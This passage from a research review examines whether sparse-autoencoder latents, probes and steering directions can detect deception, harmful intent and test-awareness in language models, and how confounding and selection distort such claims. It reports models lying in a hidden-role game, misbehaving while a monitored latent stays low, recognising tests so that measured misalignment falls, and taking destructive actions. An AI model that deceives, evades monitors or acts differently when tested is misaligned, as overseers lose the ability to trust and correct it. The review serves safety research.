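With longer training, however, the misalignment came back, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to produce it through other features or layers. This is a problem for monitoring as well as prevention. If a developer monitors a latent and also trains against it, the model may misbehave while the latent's activation stays low, and the low reading would be falsely reassuring.

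### Latents labelled "deception"

The persona studies began with a known change in behaviour and worked back to the latents. An auditor might instead start from the labels, looking up the latents for deception and checking whether they activate. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which team they belong to. The model reads a transcript in which it is the secret leader of one team and the other players demand to know its allegiance. The game has a rule against lying, but nobody enforces it. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

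In a Gemma model, SAE latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected latents, for secrecy, activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than 100 deception-related latents up or down did not stop the model from lying. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it worked for at least some concepts.

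These results are preliminary. Some models played only twice. Lying is also part of this kind of game, so the model's internal state may reflect role-playing more than deceit. The labels are another weakness, because they describe the texts that activate a latent, not what the latent does. A latent labelled "deception" may respond to deception as a topic and miss a lie such as "I am a Snail", which contains no word related to deceit.

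SAE latents seem to contain information about lying, even if their labels don't help people find it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers to detect several types of lie in Gemma-2-27B, using either raw activations or SAE latents from one layer. On most datasets, the latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly worse, but they helped in some tests where deception overlapped with harmful requests. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that unlabelled latents, taken together, separated responses that went along with insider trading from refusals. However, the latents that differed most concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation and trades, so they may have distinguished the responses by subject matter rather than honesty.

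### Sparse latents or plain probes?

If a classifier has to be trained anyway, it may not need an SAE. A linear probe can learn a direction from the raw activations, though nobody has broken that direction down into simpler parts.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They expected SAEs to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn something irrelevant.

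To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the results. With plentiful data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse overall than without SAE probes. Adding them made no meaningful difference when data was scarce or unbalanced. Validation data can't be trusted when labels are wrong, so for that case they compared SAE probes directly with an ordinary probe, and again found no advantage.

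SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language. The latents' descriptions helped somewhat. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions sounded, and in two of three tasks a probe using only the top-ranked latent did better on the changed data than one using all eight. For detecting mentions of a living room, the model ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a latent about scientific experiments last. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare against.

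A test at Google DeepMind was closer to a real safety problem. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. They used some jailbreaks for training and others for testing. They also included requests that only look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe with a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data, and one with about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and it did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost information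 about harmful intent that no choice of latents could recover.

The team suggests that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts, or that it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour. SAE probes had helped it notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have used to tell them apart.

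This is compatible with the OpenAI study. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already have thought of the problem. Wang and colleagues did not know what had changed inside their models, and the SAE gave them a list of candidates to test. They found the SAE quicker than simpler methods. A probe is usually the better tool for detecting a known danger, but sparse latents may be more useful for suggesting what an unknown danger is.

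### Directions built from stories

Researchers can also choose the concepts first and then find a direction for each. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, did this for 1,036 pairs of opposites related to safety, such as pursuing a goal honestly and exploiting the reward. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories about one side and 1,000 about the other, matched in setting, language and genre. The direction is the difference between the average activations:

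$$v = \mu_{concept} - \mu_{opposite}$$

Anything the two sets of stories share, such as their setting, should cancel out. Two million stories cost about $500 in total.

A direction's meaning depends partly on the opposite chosen, since honesty contrasted with deception may give a different direction from honesty contrasted with tact. It also depends on the number of stories used. Directions built from eight stories a side classified new stories fairly well, with median scores of 0.81 to 0.93, where guessing earns 0.5. But two directions for the same pair, built from different sets of eight, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity rose above 0.9 with 128 stories and above 0.99 with 500. A direction can therefore pass a detection test while largely reflecting incidental details of the stories used to build it.

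The directions worked outside the stories. Scherbakov and colleagues searched real conversations and web pages and, for every pair, found at least one passage where a strong reading matched the concept. This test was easy to pass, because they searched 128,000 texts from each source and checked only the strongest candidates. The search doesn't show how often the directions miss a concept. Unusual behaviours related to attacks on safety had some of the fewest confirmed examples, and they are among the behaviours a monitor would most need to catch.

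Steering scores reached 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2 for three models. The best-chosen SAE latents in Arad and colleagues' tests scored about 0.5 on a similar scale, though the prompts and judges differed. Steering also suppressed harmful answers under one type of jailbreak without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

Researchers choose the concept before they find these directions, so they don't have to guess what a direction means, as they do with a latent. But a direction learned from stories about liars may detect descriptions of deception better than deception by the model itself.

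### Concepts, conduct and silence

Anthropic made the same distinction when it first found such features in one of its commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported latents for deception, power-seeking, bias and dangerous content, and steering with them changed what the model wrote. But they warned against reading too much into the latents' existence, because a model can know about lies, or be able to lie, without lying.

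A model needs a concept of fraud to summarise a fraud trial, recognise a fraudulent email or refuse to write one. A capable model without that concept would be more worrying in some ways. Many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet respond both to an instance of something and to discussion of it, such as code with a security flaw and an article about security flaws. So even an active latent does not show whether the model is doing something or only discussing it.

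When lies are rare, a latent that activates on most of them can still flag mostly honest answers. Suppose a latent activates on 90 per cent of a model's lies and 5 per cent of its honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 answers, the latent flags 90 of the 100 lies and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest answers, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged answers are lies. The toxic persona latent was better evidence because Wang and colleagues compared its activation with that in the original model on the same questions, then changed the activation to see whether the behaviour changed.

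Finding no active latent for deception is weak evidence of safety, because the SAE's dictionary may not include the concept, the label may be wrong, or the information may lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which about 65 per cent never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. They reported only that their SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer, and they described their set of features as incomplete.

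How reassuring a negative result is depends on how often the method would catch a bad model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, and the latents being checked stay inactive in 95 per cent of honest models. Finding them inactive lowers the chance of deception only to 8.6 per cent if they also stay inactive in 80 per cent of deceptive models, but to about 0.1 per cent if they stay inactive in just 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, because measuring it would require a collection of models known to be deceptive in realistic ways. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

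### What safety assessments have used

Developers have begun to include this kind of evidence in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and risks. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had used SAE features and two other interpretability methods on Claude Opus 4.6 as an experiment. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, had a section on the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

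Researchers can use these methods to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since good behaviour in a test means less if the model would act differently elsewhere. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains that Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations even when the model wrote nothing about it, then suppressed those signs to see whether the behaviour changed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, objects that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model never writes down. It also argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model recognised tests, and that some verdicts were more confident than the methods justified.

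Interpretability can add to findings about a model's behaviour. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model was "aware" at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, teaching the model that such actions are wrong would not be enough to fix the problem. But a feature for transgression would show only that the model represented the action as wrong, not that this representation influenced what it did.

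Cases in which interpretability changed the overall verdict are harder to find. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The public evidence for its review consisted of that report, the system card, outside research and METR's own evaluations. METR probably got its interpretability findings mainly from Anthropic's documents.

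In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

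## Could confounding and selection explain the correlations?

Even a strong and repeatable correlation between interpretability and competence would leave open why the two go together. Let $I$ stand for interpretability and $C$ for competence, and let an arrow mean that changing one thing would change the other. A correlation could then arise in any of these ways:

$$I \rightarrow C \qquad\quad C \rightarrow I \qquad\quad I \leftarrow Z \rightarrow C \qquad\quad I \rightarrow \boxed{S} \leftarrow C$$

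$I \rightarrow C$ means that interpretable features improve a network, perhaps because they interfere less with one another. $C \rightarrow I$ means that becoming good at a task makes features easier to read, perhaps because a network that separates dogs from cats cleanly gives raters clearer examples. $Z$ is a confounder, which affects both $I$ and $C$. $S$ is selection into the study, and the box shows that researchers see only the models or features that were selected.

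Making a network's features more interpretable would improve the network only under $I \rightarrow C$. But a correlation produced by $Z$ could still help someone guess which of several finished models is best, as long as they all had the same kind of training.

### Shared causes

Several of the results so far have a plausible confounder:

| Possible shared cause | Effect on interpretability | Effect on the outcome | Result it could affect |
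|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of training data | General features are easier to name than memorised details | Better performance on new inputs | CoinRun agents |
| Sparsity | Latents that activate rarely tend to be more specific | May change how well latents steer | The 90 SAEs of Wang and colleagues |
| Layer | Late layers have more class-selective units | Some layers have more spare units | Ablations by Morcos and colleagues |
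| How often a feature activates | A unit active on few images can be very selective | Removing it changes few answers | The same ablations |
| Locality | People can point to a small active area | May suit some visual tasks better than others | The six transformers of Colin and colleagues |
| Model size | Larger models had larger dictionaries, with more specific latents | Larger models predict text better | Pythia models tested by Heap and colleagues |

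A shared cause can produce a very strong correlation by itself. In this invented example, four models learned from narrow data and four from varied data:

| Training data | Interpretability and accuracy of each model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.3 and 60%, 0.3 and 70%, 0.4 and 60%, 0.4 and 70% | 0 |
| Varied | 0.7 and 80%, 0.7 and 90%, 0.8 and 80%, 0.8 and 90% | 0 |
| All eight models | | 0.87 |

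Within each group, a model's interpretability doesn't predict its accuracy, but across all eight models the correlation is 0.87, with a p-value of about 0.005. The significance test only addresses whether chance could explain this correlation, so it can't rule out confounding.

The CoinRun results could have this structure. There are two agents for each number of training levels, so one could check whether the more interpretable agent in each pair also did better, but seven pairs are too few to settle much.

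Features within one network can confound each other too. Suppose the output depends on a latent's activation $x$ with strength $\alpha$, and on some other activation $u$ with strength $\gamma$. If $u$ rises by $\delta$ on average whenever $x$ rises by 1, a line fitted to $x$ alone has the slope:

$$\alpha + \gamma\delta$$

With invented values of 0.1 for $\alpha$, 0.5 for $\gamma$ and 2 for $\delta$, the fitted slope is 1.1, or 11 times the latent's own effect. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between a fitted slope and the first-order effect of an intervention is exactly the sum of three terms, one of which comes from this kind of omitted variable. The other two arise when the output responds nonlinearly and when the size of the intervention is correlated with the model's sensitivity to it. In their four models, the fitted slopes were typically tens to hundreds of times too large, but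 that gap came from all three terms combined, not confounding alone.

### Selection of features and models

Selection can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network has 100 features. Half are interpretable, half are influential, and the two properties are unrelated, so there are 25 features of each combination. A researcher keeps a feature if it is easy to describe or if removing it changes the output, and discards the 25 that are neither:

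| | Influential | Not influential |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 25 | 25 |
| Not interpretable | 25 | 0 (25 discarded) |

Among the features that remain, half of the interpretable ones are influential, compared with all of the uninterpretable ones, which had to be influential to get into the collection. The correlation is now −0.5. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

The correlation depends heavily on how features are chosen. If the researcher had kept all the influential features and no others, half of them would have been interpretable and no correlation would have appeared. Choosing by influence alone can still weaken a real correlation by narrowing the range of effects, which may be one reason the steering correlation disappeared among strong latents.

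A model may also be selected for comparison because it is accurate or because interpretability researchers already know it well. GoogLeNet, for example, is old and relatively inaccurate, but people have studied its units for years. If such models remain in comparisons for that reason, accuracy and interpretability will look more negatively correlated than they are.

### Selection by the researcher

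Showing only a feature's top activations makes it look cleaner than it is. The ten strongest images for a unit might all show dogs, while the next thousand show dogs, carpets and bread. There is no reason to expect weaker activations to be equally messy in every unit, so which of two networks looks more interpretable could depend on how far down the ranking of activations the raters look.

Choosing striking examples is reasonable in early work, where the aim is to show that something can happen. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues openly chose simple-looking circuits for their weight-sparse transformers. This becomes a problem when readers treat such examples as typical.

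Publication adds another filter. A study of six models needs a correlation of at least 0.81 to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. If journals and blogs carried only the significant results, every published correlation from a six-model study would be 0.81 or more, even if the true value were 0.2. And if 20 teams each tested a relationship that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one would find a significant result is:

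$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger causal claims than their evidence supports. They sort claims using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Their running example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. The last column applies the same levels to competence:

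| Level | Question about refusal | Question about competence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Do models with more interpretable features perform better? |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Does making features more interpretable improve performance? |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt that got past the safeguards, what change would have made the model refuse? | Would this model have answered this question correctly if its features had been more interpretable? |

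If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. Another concept, held in an earlier layer, might affect both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested. There may still be other refusal mechanisms, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim covers one run of the model on one prompt, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

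The top two levels are easier to confuse in neural networks than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a patient can't both take and not take a pill on the same day. Joshi and colleagues hold that a rerun isn't enough without a model that specifies what stays fixed when the activation changes. That seems right for claims about a concept such as harmfulness, since the changed activation may carry other things too, but too strict for claims about only the activation itself.

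Automated interpretability scores are at the level of association, and so are comparisons between finished models, including the one with 835 image models.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how common such gaps are. Of the claims they could score, 53.5 per cent were worded more strongly than the method allowed. Usually a researcher had intervened on a model and then described the result in words like "encodes" or "the circuit", which Joshi and colleagues classed as counterfactual. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.

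The figure depends on how one reads those words. Many people write "the circuit" to mean the one they found, and the rate falls to 47 per cent without the claims that rest only on such conventions. A language model did the main annotation, and agreement among seven models on the size of the gap was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect). Joshi and colleagues call the study a pilot about wording and say it doesn't show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

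### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotional content. The researchers had deliberately tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. In 10,000 such tests, about 500 would pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance.

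*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. A full analysis can produce a convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing, as with SAEs on random transformers. Correcting for multiple tests removes the simplest false positives. Others remain because the effect is large compared with guessing and looks small only when compared with a random network.

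The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on alternative networks and count how many do as well as the real one. If $B$ is the number of alternative networks and $k$ of them score at least as high, the p-value is:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real one, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. The test is valid for any number of alternatives, but with only a few, the p-value can't be very low.

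One experiment compared probes on BERT, an early language model, with probes on 100 randomly reset copies of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. Random layers still pass along telling words such as "awful", so this doesn't mean BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

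The third test, which used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, was more favourable to the trained model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network. Most of the location information was already in the embeddings, but the trained layers added some.

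A network with random weights shows what the architecture and input provide without training, and a partly trained network shows what later training added. A randomly rotated layer, as in Bau and colleagues' work, shows whether the unit axes are more interpretable than other directions. Researchers who claim that more competent networks have more interpretable features should state which of these baselines their results exceed.

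### Many explanations for one network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the deeper problem to a lack of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence fits only that explanation, apart from differences that don't matter, such as the order of the parts. In the paper's example, an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit using $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both will reproduce the output. Preferring the simplest circuit still leaves two candidates, because $A$ alone and $B$ alone are equally simple.

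A better intervention helps separate the candidate circuits. If the experimenter sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the output becomes 1, but it would be 0 if only $B$ mattered. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $A$ alone in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the candidate explanations for networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network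 that behaved like each one under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation has few cases to match, and realistic tasks may rule out far more explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still had 3,209 valid circuits.

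This creates another selection effect. When thousands of explanations fit, a researcher can report the neatest one, and the network will seem more interpretable than if the researcher had picked at random. Larger networks may also have more explanations to choose from. If they are also more competent, size could produce a correlation between competence and the neatness of published explanations without making any network easier to understand.

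### Does a method that works need a unique explanation?

Many researchers would say that it doesn't. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for goals it can't test yet.

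Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers learned that the tests were misleading even though they understood the model very incompletely.

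Proxy tasks can also show that a reasonable belief is wrong. For example, tests of SAE probes contradicted the team's expectation that interpretable classifiers would cope better with unfamiliar data.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. They argue that researchers who know what makes a feature identifiable can tell which assumption to check before relying on it. They admit that nobody has yet shown that their approach predicts failures.

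Google DeepMind concedes part of this, noting that a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the same pragmatic view but adds that usefulness benchmarks can also produce false positives unless they include a random baseline and a measure of uncertainty. For the Sonnet 4.5 result, the natural baseline is to subtract other vectors of the same length and see whether misaligned behaviour rises as much.

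If an auditor can show that a feature exposes planted flaws in models they have never seen, it matters little whether another explanation fits equally well. This pragmatic defence is weaker when someone judges a whole network competent or safe because its features are readable, since that judgement is justified only if readability predicts competence or safety in networks where nobody has checked the relationship.

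### Changing interpretability and nothing else

Moving from association to intervention means changing interpretability and watching what happens to competence. But nobody can set a network's interpretability directly. Researchers change the training ($R$), which also has other effects ($O$):

$$R \rightarrow I \rightarrow C \qquad\qquad R \rightarrow O \rightarrow C$$

With class selectivity, for example, $O$ includes the competing training goal, and with sparse weights it includes the inactive neurons. In either case, a change in performance could come entirely through $O$.

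*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) describes two further problems with testing a property by adding it to the training goal. The addition can make training harder, so that the network never reaches the intended value. Ordinary training may also already encourage the property, so rewarding it changes little even if the property matters. For interpretability, this means that if rewarding readable units fails to improve a network, that is weak evidence that readable units are useless.

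The rotation experiment comes closest to a clean intervention, but it concerns only the individual units of a finished network.

Researchers could separate some of these effects by comparing networks rewarded for selective units with control networks that have the same reward applied to random directions in each layer. Both groups would have an extra training goal, but only the first group's goal would target single units. The control would be imperfect because functions like ReLU act on individual units, which may make one goal easier to reach than the other.

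### A study that would settle the matter

Jiang and colleagues provide a good precedent. They wanted to know which of more than 40 measures predict how well a network generalises, and they trained over 10,000 image classifiers to find out. They varied seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, and trained every network until it reached the same loss. They then compared networks that differed in only one setting. If $\tau$ is Kendall's coefficient within such a group, the score for setting $i$ is the average over all the groups, and the final score is the average over the $n$ settings:

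$$\psi_i = \text{average of } \tau \text{ when only setting } i \text{ varies} \qquad\qquad \Psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i$$

To show why this helps, they considered a measure that captures a network's depth and is otherwise random. It scores 0.362 when all the networks are pooled, but only 0.11 on the matched comparison. Wang and colleagues applied this method to their SAEs and report 0.25 on the matched comparison and 0.30 on the pooled data, although their groups were only partly matched.

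A study of interpretability could train models using three values each for training data variety, width, depth and weight decay. Training each of the 81 combinations from five random starting points would produce 405 models. Comparing only models that share all four settings would remove confounding by those settings. These comparisons should have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.16.

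The researchers would have to fix the number of models beforehand. For a simple comparison of independent models, the number needed to detect a correlation $r$ four times out of five is roughly:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{\text{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

A study would need 85 models to detect a correlation of 0.3, and more if the interpretability scores are noisy. If half the variation in the scores were measurement error, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21, and the study would need about 170 models.

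Raters should see randomly chosen features, with examples from each feature's full activation range, and should not know which model a feature came from. The sample should also include features from untrained and rotated networks, to give each score a baseline. Colin and colleagues used about 2,200 responses per model, and at that rate 405 models would need about 900,000. It would be more practical to score every model automatically and have people check a subset of the scores.

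The researchers would also specify their main measures of competence and safety and their analysis in advance, and publish whatever they found. If more interpretable models did better even among those with identical settings, the usual confounders could not explain it, but a property that varies by chance between training runs, such as locality, still could. Jiang and colleagues tried to address this kind of problem with a conditional independence test, but had to assume that settings affect generalisation only through the measure under study. That assumption would be unreasonable here, because varied data can surely improve a model without making it more interpretable. The study would therefore also need to alter the training of some groups of models, using several methods with different side effects and a control for each.

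Hundreds of models are affordable only if they are small, so the answer might not hold for the largest models. It would also apply only to the claim that interpretability is a sign of a good model.

Testing whether reading features is useful requires a different experiment. Google DeepMind describes a study in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who didn't know the goal, practised finding it. A larger version could give auditors a mixture of flawed and sound models and randomly assign each auditor to a set of tools. Some would get only behavioural tests, some would also get descriptions of the model's features, and some would get the same descriptions attached to the wrong features. If auditors with accurate descriptions found more flaws than the other two groups without raising more false alarms, the benefit would have to come from the content of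 the descriptions. Flaws that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so auditors would probably be less successful with real models.
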